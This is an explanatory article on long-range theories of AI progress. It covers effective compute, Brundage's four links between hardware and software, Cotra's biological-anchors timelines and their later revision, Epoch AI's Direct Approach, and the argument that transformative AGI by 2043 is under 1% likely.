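# Long-range theories of AI progress that combine hardware and software

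## What a long-range theory of AI progress has to contain

Long-range theories of AI progress attempt to describe how AI could develop over the next one to twenty years. They deal mainly with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these parameters by working through data. Neural networks have improved because computing hardware has become cheaper and more plentiful, and because researchers have found better software, meaning new network designs, training methods and ways of preparing data. Long-range theories combine both causes to try to predict what AI systems will be able to do, and when.

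Forecasters, economists and AI researchers have built long-range theories of AI progress. Some want to know when AI could transform the economy, and others want to know how much a limit on chips would slow that progress. Their answers differ widely, partly because they connect hardware to software in different ways.

### Basic terms

Researchers count computing work, or compute, in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train one model. The largest known total in the key findings of the research institute Epoch AI is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Experiment compute is used to test ideas for better models, and inference compute is used to run a finished model. The same chips can often do all three jobs, so a company that uses more of them for one has fewer for the others.

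Price-performance is the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is the software counterpart. One method is twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same performance with half the training compute. Algorithmic progress is growth in that efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques in the term, as well as new algorithms.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's performance improves with training compute, model size and data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that tenfold more training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and that this has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They add that scaling laws are observed patterns and could break down at scales nobody has tried.

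The time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. In the 2025 data that Bengio and colleagues summarise, the best systems had a time horizon on software tasks of about 2.5 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 20 or 30 minutes at 80%.

### Extrapolations, simulations and scenarios

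A trend extrapolation extends a past rate of growth into the future. For instance, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by roughly 3,000. The method is transparent and needs little data, but it does not explain why the rate should hold.

A simulation model replaces the fixed rate with equations that a computer solves one step at a time. Spending in one year buys chips, the chips allow experiments, the experiments improve the algorithms, and the better AI earns money for the next year's chips. Users can change one assumption, such as the number of chips that factories produce, and see how it affects the rest of the model. The drawback is that the model requires estimates of many quantities.

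A scenario is a dated, concrete account of one way events could go, with or without a probability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote four for the *International AI Safety Report*, all set in 2030, and judged them all plausible. If progress stalls, AI systems do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable. If it slows, they become useful assistants. If it continues, they complete many professional tasks that take a person a month, and if it accelerates, they match or surpass people in cognitive work. Each scenario has a precedent. For stalled progress it is the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960, and for accelerating progress it is the cost of reading DNA, which fell faster than exponentially. Many works mix the forms. For example, a scenario may take its dates from a simulation whose starting values come from trends.

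### Brundage's four links between hardware and software

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, made an early case for building such theories explicitly. He complained that people arguing about technological unemployment or runaway AI progress relied on models of progress that they never spelled out, so nobody could test their assumptions or derive a number from them. Existing research on evaluating AI described what systems could do at one moment but left out how they had got there. He also pointed out that forecasting studies had found quantitative forecasts generally better than qualitative ones, and, for AI, forecasts from models better than forecasts from intuition. Besides prediction, he wanted written models to expose their assumptions to criticism and help people decide what to do now.

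Brundage did not build the model himself. His main contribution was to separate four ways in which hardware and software affect each other.

Faster hardware improves how well a given algorithm can perform. Brundage's example was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. GPUs let researchers train larger networks on more data in a reasonable time, and the same kind of algorithm then solved harder problems. Scaling laws later quantified this relationship.

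Software makes larger hardware usable. A thousand chips are of little help if the training method can only run on one. In 2012, DistBelief let researchers spread the training of a neural network over a large computing cluster, and in 2015 Gorila did the same for networks that learn by trial and reward. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that how many GPUs a researcher can get depends mostly on money, while how many can work productively on one problem is a scientific question. Getting chips to work productively is still difficult. When Epoch AI checked its estimate of what Nvidia's GB300 chip can do against the language model Kimi K3, the measured throughput was about half the calculated figure, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

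Hardware and software can also substitute for each other in speed, since either a better algorithm or a faster machine can finish the same task sooner. Hernandez and Brown found that ShuffleNet, an image-recognition network, matched the 2012 network AlexNet five years later with an 18-fold gain in inference efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that one Nvidia GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 for running AI agents. A company that needs eight times the capacity can therefore look for it in new chips or in a model that does the same job with an eighth of the computation.

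The fourth link is indirect, and it matters most in later disputes. Cheaper and faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and more experiments find better algorithms. In architecture search, for example, a computer tries out many network designs and keeps those that work. Hernandez and Brown report that EfficientNet, whose designers credited much of its performance to such a search, needed 1.8 times less training compute than ShuffleNet to reach AlexNet's level. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of AI companies' spending on compute now goes to research and development, which includes such experiments.

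From these links Brundage concluded that a model of AI progress should include hardware as an explicit variable with its own uncertainty, rather than as part of a general trend. He also wanted the model to include research effort and the supply of training data. He had little evidence on how strong the links were. His best evidence was a 2013 study in which Katja Grace found that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware to improvement in several areas, including chess, Go and physics simulation.

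### How to calculate effective compute

Effective compute combines hardware and software in one number by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency, relative to a base year. Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, illustrated the method with the years 2012 to 2018. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and the compute needed to reach AlexNet's level had fallen by a factor of 25, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. This figure is an estimate of how much more compute it would have taken to reach the 2018 level by enlarging 2012 models, with more parameters and data and some tuning but no new ideas.

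Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers on what might follow human-level AI, use three factors:

- hardware gives about 1.5 times more compute per dollar each year;
- investment in compute hardware grows about 2.5 times a year;
- algorithmic efficiency grows about 3 times a year.

The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, or roughly 10. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute increases a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten.

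Bengio and colleagues start from the largest training runs, where compute has grown about fivefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency has grown between twofold and sixfold a year, so effective compute has grown between 10-fold and 30-fold a year. Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies effective compute by 10^10 and the higher rate by about 6 × 10^14, roughly 60,000 times more. Even the rounding of the lower rate from 11.25 to 10 reduces the ten-year total by a factor of about three. The choice of base year also matters. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the possible growth of training compute by 2030 as 125-fold in one place and about 3,000-fold in another, which correspond to three and five years of fivefold annual growth.

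The calculation also assumes that the old methods would eventually have reached the same performance. Hernandez and Brown doubted this for new abilities. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a 2013 system for playing Atari games, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more. They thought their own estimate of algorithmic progress was too low because it compared methods on a task that machines could already do, which leaves out such gains.

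### Seven requirements

Brundage's links and the weak points of the effective-compute calculation suggest what a useful long-range theory needs. It should project hardware supply, give a rule for software progress, describe the links between the two, and map both to AI abilities. It should also cover AI's feedback on its own research, outside limits and political choices, and give signs that readers can check after one, five, ten and twenty years.

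A long-range theory needs **a projection of hardware supply**, and past growth in training compute is a poor guide to it. According to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 each year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If both rates continued, the compute used in the largest training run would double each year relative to chip sales, making its share about a thousand times larger after ten years. At some point, growth in training compute has to slow to the rate of growth in supply.

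Supply is also limited, because investment cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft came to 2.3% of US output over the first nine months of 2026. Not all of that money went on AI or stayed in the United States. But if this spending multiplied by 2.5 each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use for investment, it would exceed total US output in a little over four years. They acknowledge that investment may slow, but calculate that better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year.

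Part of the past growth also came from switching existing GPU manufacturing capacity to AI, which can't be repeated. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022, and predicts that some of the conditions behind this growth will not last.

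A long-range theory also needs a defined measure of hardware growth. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold measured in simple 8-bit operations and 4.6-fold measured by how much AI agent work they can run, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Agents work with long texts held in memory, and the newest chips have improved most at moving data. A theory that uses a single growth rate for hardware would therefore be wrong about either training or inference.

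**A rule for software progress.** A theory needs a rule that states what the rate of software progress depends on, as well as an estimate of the rate. Estimates differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, presents three in which the required compute halves every six to eight months, close to the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues assume. Views also differ on whether the rate depends on the number of researchers, their experiments or simply the passage of time. Brundage suggested measuring research effort in years of work, adjusted for quality. Effort matters because research tends to get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A theory that assumes a constant threefold yearly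 gain predicts a 59,000-fold improvement in ten years but doesn't account for the research effort needed to achieve it.

**The links between hardware and software.** Anyone who multiplies separate trends treats them as independent. On the figures of Genewein and colleagues, a world whose stock of chips stopped growing would still gain threefold a year from software. Brundage's fourth link casts doubt on that, since researchers would have less new hardware for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take nearly the opposite position. They assume that the growth rate of the time horizon keeps a fixed proportion to the growth rate of compute:

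future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth halves, a time horizon that used to double every seven months doubles every fourteen, and if compute stops growing, the horizon does too. Applied to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, this rule implies that a slowdown delays long and highly reliable tasks the most, because those milestones fall furthest into the slow period. A government considering limits on chips would get very different advice depending on whether a theory assumes that software progress depends on compute, and a theory that leaves out this link assumes without argument that it doesn't.

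**A map from hardware and software to abilities.** Employers and regulators cannot observe a ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute, so a theory has to translate it into abilities. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities will grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between as effective compute grows exponentially. Scaling laws help only in part, because they predict technical scores. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with scaling laws. Some abilities have also appeared suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

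Predicting economic effects requires a further step, from what AI can do to whether people will use it. Brundage observed that a system may beat people in almost every case and fail disastrously in the rest, which would make it useless to a company afraid of lawsuits. Medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs three to five more years before hospitals use it widely. A forecaster who leaves out this step can predict compute correctly and still be wrong by years about the economic effects.

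A long-range theory of AI progress has to include the feedback of AI on its own research. If AI systems help to design their successors, the output of the theory becomes one of its inputs, and the shape of growth can change. If a quantity x grows at a constant rate k, then dx/dt = kx, and x grows exponentially but stays finite at every date. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to x, then dx/dt = kx², and the solution x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t) goes to infinity at time 1/(kx₀). No physical quantity can do that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S long before then, though nobody knows where. They still argue for taking the feedback seriously, because at tenfold growth a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year. That would match the increase in human researchers that Moore's law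 has required since the 1970s, although artificial researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

Forecasters disagree about how much this will matter soon. In a pilot study cited by Bengio and colleagues, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that, within the next few years, six years' worth of progress would happen in two. Generalist forecasters with strong records gave 8%. A theory needs both feedback and friction to treat such a speedup as uncertain, because leaving out feedback rules it out and including feedback without friction makes it certain.

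A long-range theory also has to account for outside limits and political choices. Bengio and colleagues think that compute for the largest models can keep growing at its present rate until about 2030 if investment continues. By then, the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build. High-quality text may also run short, although companies can generate some of their own training data.

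People can also choose to slow AI progress. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown after accidents, misuse or a public backlash as a bottleneck, with competition between companies and countries working against it. Both forces already exist. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues described protests against data centres in many communities in the summer of 2026. That November, the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in an election in which many candidates had campaigned against data centres. A theory that leaves out politics forecasts what would happen if nobody intervened, but readers can easily mistake it for an unconditional forecast.

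**Signs that can be checked.** A theory about the 2040s is of little use if it can't be tested before then. After one year, readers can compare its figures for chip sales and training compute with Epoch AI's. They may soon have a direct measure of the models too. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* (December 2026) that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

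After five years, the size of the largest training runs, their power demand and the length of the tasks that AI completes should show whether a theory's hardware path and its mapping to abilities were roughly right. Costs are a good test after ten years. If the fourfold yearly fall that Genewein and colleagues describe continues, an AI workload that now takes $1 billion of computing will cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. For twenty years ahead, a theorist can predict little more than the shape of the curve, for example whether AI research will have sped up through its own feedback or levelled off. Short-term technology forecasts have generally done better than long-term ones, as Brundage noted, which makes the early signs more important. They test the theory only if the theorist states beforehand which results would count against it.

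## Biological anchors and the date when enough computing becomes affordable

Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors was one of the earliest long-range theories to derive a date from explicit assumptions about hardware and software. In a 2020 draft, Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked when an AI project could afford the compute to train a transformative model, meaning a single model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she estimated it from the human brain and its evolution. When Cotra (2020) announced the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs were still poorly known.

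Epoch AI's summary of the report gives several reasons for treating compute as the main constraint. Researchers proposed many of the successful algorithms decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. Compute is also easier to count than ideas or data. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force way to build transformative AI, so the date when this becomes affordable may be a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives.

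### The affordability calculation

Cotra began with the training compute that a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020. She lowered this requirement each year for algorithmic progress and compared it with the compute that the largest project could buy. A project can afford the model in year Y if

spending(Y) × FLOP per dollar(Y) ≥ R × 2^(−(Y − 2020)/h)

Here R is the requirement with 2020 methods, and h is the number of years in which better algorithms halve it.

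For hardware, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. She capped spending on one run at 1% of the output of the largest national economy, based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. For algorithms, she assumed that the compute needed for training would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and she capped the total gain.

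Because R is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, Cotra gave it a probability distribution. The probability that enough computing is affordable by a given year is the share of that distribution at or below the amount of computing the largest project could afford by then.

### The six anchors

The distribution for R is a weighted mixture of six estimates, which Epoch AI summarises as follows.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
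|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra gave it little weight because human engineering is usually less efficient than nature. The anchor also implied a substantial chance that a model trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft II, would already be transformative.

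The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. The anchor treats evolution as a search that eventually came across the human brain, but human designers can presumably search more efficiently.

The three neural network anchors start from the computation that the brain performs each second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would use a similar amount of computation per second and have as many parameters as neural networks of 2020 typically had for that amount. She then used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. The remaining unknown is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.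 This is about a second of human reading time for a language model that predicts the next word, but it could be months for a model that learns to run a company.

Short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, medium ones from there to about 12 days, and long ones from there to about 32 years. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are half a minute, nine hours and one year. Moving up one category lengthens the horizon a thousandfold and raises the compute estimate about 300-fold. Cotra considered horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

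The genome anchor also starts from the brain's computation per second, but it gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Training then resembles evolution, in which each test of a genome takes years, so Cotra paired this anchor only with long horizons.

### From an anchor to a date

The table below uses the short-horizon anchor to show how the calculation leads to a date. Cotra estimated in 2020 that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP. The table assumes that this figure doubles every 2.5 years, that spending rises steadily from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, and that the computing requirement halves every three years, a rate within Cotra's range.

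| Year | Largest training budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP the project can buy | FLOP it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2030 | $4.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^31 |
| 2035 | $22 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^30 |
| 2039 | $74 billion | 1.9 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^30 |

In 2025 the project can buy less than a ten-thousandth of the computing it needs. That fraction grows about 2.3-fold a year, so the model becomes affordable in 2039.

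The medium-horizon anchor requires 300 times as much compute. In 2040 the project still has less than a hundredth of the compute it needs, and a few years later spending reaches the limit of 1% of the economy. After that, progress comes almost entirely from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and the model becomes affordable in about 2047. The anchor that requires the most compute therefore gives a date close to the middle of Cotra's overall distribution.

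With all anchors combined, the probability that a transformative model would be affordable was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for very early dates, because it left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably find other routes by then.

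### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040. She now gave it a probability of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered her estimate of what an AI system would need to be able to do. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning, because faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Her 2020 forecasting model did not include this feedback from AI to research. The narrower requirement also made short horizons more plausible, since programming offers plentiful data and quick tests. She gave explicit weight to the possibility that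 a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain would be enough.

She also corrected an error in the hardware estimate. Her reference chip was already being phased out in 2020, and its successor was two to three times better per dollar. Large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and they got more useful work from each chip than she had assumed. Together, these corrections raised the starting value almost tenfold. In the worked example, a tenfold correction brings the date forward from 2039 to about 2036.

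A finding about scaling laws, by contrast, implied a later date. Cotra's report had assumed that training data should grow with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, but in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that it should grow in direct proportion. Because Cotra fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, more data per parameter meant more training compute.

This result is odd, because Chinchilla showed how to get better performance from the same compute. One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argued that Chinchilla undermined the comparison with brains. Animals would have to live twice as long to double their training data, so their brains may be larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get. A much smaller artificial network trained on more data might therefore match them.

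### How her trends compare with what happened

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions on several of Cotra's inputs. The participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the median forecasts of the superforecasters who answered these questions into Cotra's model. The table compares Cotra's assumptions and the superforecasters' medians with later measurements.

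| Trend | Cotra | Superforecasters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years from 2025 | 8.4 years | about 9 months for all AI hardware investment |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | about 7.5 months |

Epoch AI measured the price trend for AI chips bought since 2023. The investment figure restates the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues use, and it covers much more than single training runs. The algorithmic figure comes from the threefold yearly gain in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander's retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

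In 2025 Cotra's hardware forecast looked very accurate. Her original inputs allowed the largest project to buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP that year, and Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10^26. But two errors had cancelled out. She had underestimated the compute a dollar buys by a factor of almost ten, which made her dates later. She had also budgeted $1 billion, more than a run of that size required at her corrected price, which made her dates earlier. Hardware has since become cheaper faster than she assumed, and if spending on single runs keeps up with investment in general, her spending trend after 2025 will also prove too slow. She also didn't account for training runs getting longer. All three of these make her dates later.

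The largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model and its 2023 successor by Tom Davidson implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. The models had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, while the measured gain was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this difference in algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap in effective compute growth.

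Cotra worked mainly from Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found a halving time of 16 months. She lengthened it because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet do so for transformative AI. The argument was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where much remains to improve. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model.

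In the worked example, if algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 and everything else stays the same, the short-horizon model becomes affordable in about 2029 instead of 2039, and the medium-horizon model in about 2033 instead of 2047. This ignores Cotra's cap on algorithmic gains, which would delay both dates. John Crox made a similar correction to Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's figures for all the growth rates, and got a date of 2030.

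At the faster rate, five years of threefold annual gains make Grok 4's training equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times the median of the lifetime anchor. No economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far, so Cotra was probably right to give that anchor a weight of only 5%. But an AI system might be capable of transforming the economy some years before it does so.

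The superforecasters expected hardware to improve and spending to grow much more slowly than Cotra did. With their median inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 and a probability of about 20% by 2050. The difference comes mostly from spending. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, but by 2023 Epoch AI already estimated that the largest run had cost more. Several used an outdated price list for chips. The superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra about algorithmic progress, although their question covered only image recognition.

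When the organisers asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, the median superforecaster gave it a 3.75% chance. Hadshar found that Cotra's model gives about 35% with the superforecasters' own inputs. Part of the gap may come from the question's definition, which required world output to grow by more than 15% in a year. But the superforecasters probably also doubted that enough compute would produce transformative AI at all, and correcting the price or budget estimates would not resolve that doubt.

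### Does the biological comparison tell us anything?

The best-known criticism of the report came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long expected advanced AI to be dangerous. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) is an imaginary dialogue that opens in 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec projected human-level AI for about 2010. Like Cotra, Moravec compared computers with the brain. Cotra's estimates were far higher than earlier ones, but Yudkowsky thought her approach had the same flaw as Moravec's.

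Yudkowsky argued that the compute needed for human-level AI depends on how people build it. A brain and an artificial network use computation in different ways, so the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. Researchers may find a method that needs far less compute, and nobody can tell how much less until they find it. The amount of compute evolution used does not help either, because nobody will build AI by repeating evolution. Yudkowsky also thought that Cotra's dates were too late, because if existing methods would only succeed in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

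Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), also by Alexander, addressed a simpler version of this objection, that researchers will find new ways to build AI instead of just adding compute. In a passage that *Moore's Law* reprints, he gave the example of the board game Go, which a computer could in principle play by searching every possible sequence of moves, though this would take far more compute than exists in the world. A clever Go program does something that was already possible, but more efficiently. In that sense a new method is algorithmic progress, which Cotra's model already includes as a term.

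The reply shows that the equation can include a change of method, since a new design that cuts the computing requirement a thousandfold would lower R by a factor of 1,000. But this is only useful if someone can estimate the size of the reduction in advance. Cotra estimated it from gradual improvements to image classifiers. She could not have learned from that record whether a new kind of AI would reduce R by a factor of ten or ten billion, or when it would arrive. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still holds as a claim about how uncertain R is.

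Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, defended the report on different grounds. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he wrote that most of the critique attacked assumptions about how people would develop transformative AI that Cotra had explicitly not made. He used her work to set bounds on the date, as in his essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. This is a better answer to Yudkowsky, because an upper bound remains valid if someone finds a cheaper method. It also makes the report less useful for planning, since a bound in the 2050s is compatible with transformative AI in 2030.

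The evidence since 2020 partly supports each side. Astral Codex Ten points out that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky seemed to predict has not occurred, and that progress has remained fairly smooth and measurable. With better growth rates, Cotra's equation would have given a date near 2030. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. Ten years of threefold gains also lower the requirement by far more than the difference between the short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors, so even without a new paradigm, how fast people improved their methods mattered more than the choice between those two anchors.

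Alexander found that the model's estimates barely change if one keeps only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The more exotic anchors therefore matter less than critics assumed, but the horizon length is still a large unknown. The length of task that a system can complete is different from the horizon on which it learns, so AI's success at tasks lasting seconds doesn't quite rule out the short-horizon anchor, though Alexander thinks it does. Models trained largely to predict the next word now complete tasks that take people hours, which suggests that short-horizon training can go further than Cotra first thought.

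Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made a more practical criticism in 2022, that Cotra's model was overconfident because it gave a wide distribution to the compute requirement but used fixed values for price trends and algorithmic progress. Treating the rate of algorithmic progress as uncertain too would have shown how strongly the date depended on it.

### The Direct Approach

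In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a way to estimate R without biology. They started from the scaling laws of language models. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Part of the loss is unavoidable because human writing is not fully predictable. The rest is the gap between the model and a perfect predictor, and it shrinks as training compute grows.

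This gap also determines how long the model can imitate a person before a perfect judge notices. Each token, or piece of a word, gives the judge on average as much evidence as the size of the gap. The judge therefore needs about

k = T ÷ (L − E)

tokens, where L is the model's loss, E is the unavoidable part and T is the amount of evidence the judge requires. For example, odds of ten to one correspond to T = 2.3. With a gap of 0.01, the judge needs about 230 tokens. To pass as human over a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens, a model would need a gap of about 0.0002.

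Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that a model that can write whole research papers indistinguishable from those of scientists can do the intellectual work behind those papers. The scaling law gives the compute at which the difference between the model's writing and the scientists' becomes small enough. They treated this amount of compute as an upper bound, because an AI system could do useful research without imitating people perfectly. Epoch AI then combined the estimate with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. The default inputs gave a median date for transformative AI in the 2030s, more than ten years before the median in Cotra's report.

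The Direct Approach uses a measured relationship instead of a comparison with the brain, but researchers have to extrapolate it far beyond the models they have tested. The compute estimate also depends heavily on how much text the model must produce while passing as human. In the Chinchilla scaling law, the gap between model and human text falls roughly as compute to the power 0.15, so a tenfold longer imitation takes several million times more compute. Human judges are worse than perfect ones, and if they need ten times as much text to notice the difference, the requirement falls by the same factor. Uncertainty about the length of the imitation and the skill of the judge therefore replaces Cotra's uncertainty about the training horizon. The second half of the calculation is much the same as hers, and an error in the rate of algorithmic progress would shift its dates in the same way.

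## The argument that transformative AI by 2043 is very unlikely

Cotra and the Direct Approach both estimated when enough computing would become affordable, and treated most other obstacles as adjustments. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders included the other obstacles in the main calculation. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders 2023) lists ten things that would all have to happen within twenty years, and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited essays on its views about AI.

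The probability is low in large part because the definition is demanding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use "transformative AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour. Since valuable tasks include plumbing and nursing, the definition requires robots. It excludes superhuman AI that costs too much and cheap AI that is good at only some jobs. Cotra's definition rested on AI's overall impact, so AI could meet it much earlier. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, Sanders wrote that they would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as humans, or for AI that doubled world output.

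### Ten steps and their product

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened. The same rule extends to ten steps:

P(all ten) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

Each p is the probability that a step succeeds, given that all the earlier ones have. The table gives Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates and their running product.

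| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running a human-equivalent system costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
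| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The 60% for algorithms refers to methods that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. Sanders thought such methods likely, but pointed out that twenty years is short and that AI scientists have often been overconfident.

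The step about learning speed concerns tasks that an AI system can only learn by doing them. Sanders compared AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, with self-driving cars. A computer can simulate a game of Go perfectly and determine who won, so AlphaZero could practise as fast as its chips allowed. Simulated traffic is imperfect and real collisions are expensive, so car companies had to send out fleets with human supervisors. If suitable algorithms arrived as late as 2038, AI systems would have only a few years to learn almost every human job before 2043.

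Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote the most detailed criticism in the forum discussion, thought this obstacle was much smaller. He argued that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and that thousands of copies of an AI system can practise at once. If training takes 10,000 consecutive one-hour rounds of practice, it takes a little over a year. Sanders replied that real-world interaction would limit parallel practice, but he was open to a higher figure.

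On robots, Sanders pointed out that companies rarely use remote-controlled machines, even though many people would operate one for $1 an hour. This suggests that robot bodies are not good enough for most jobs, even with a person controlling them.

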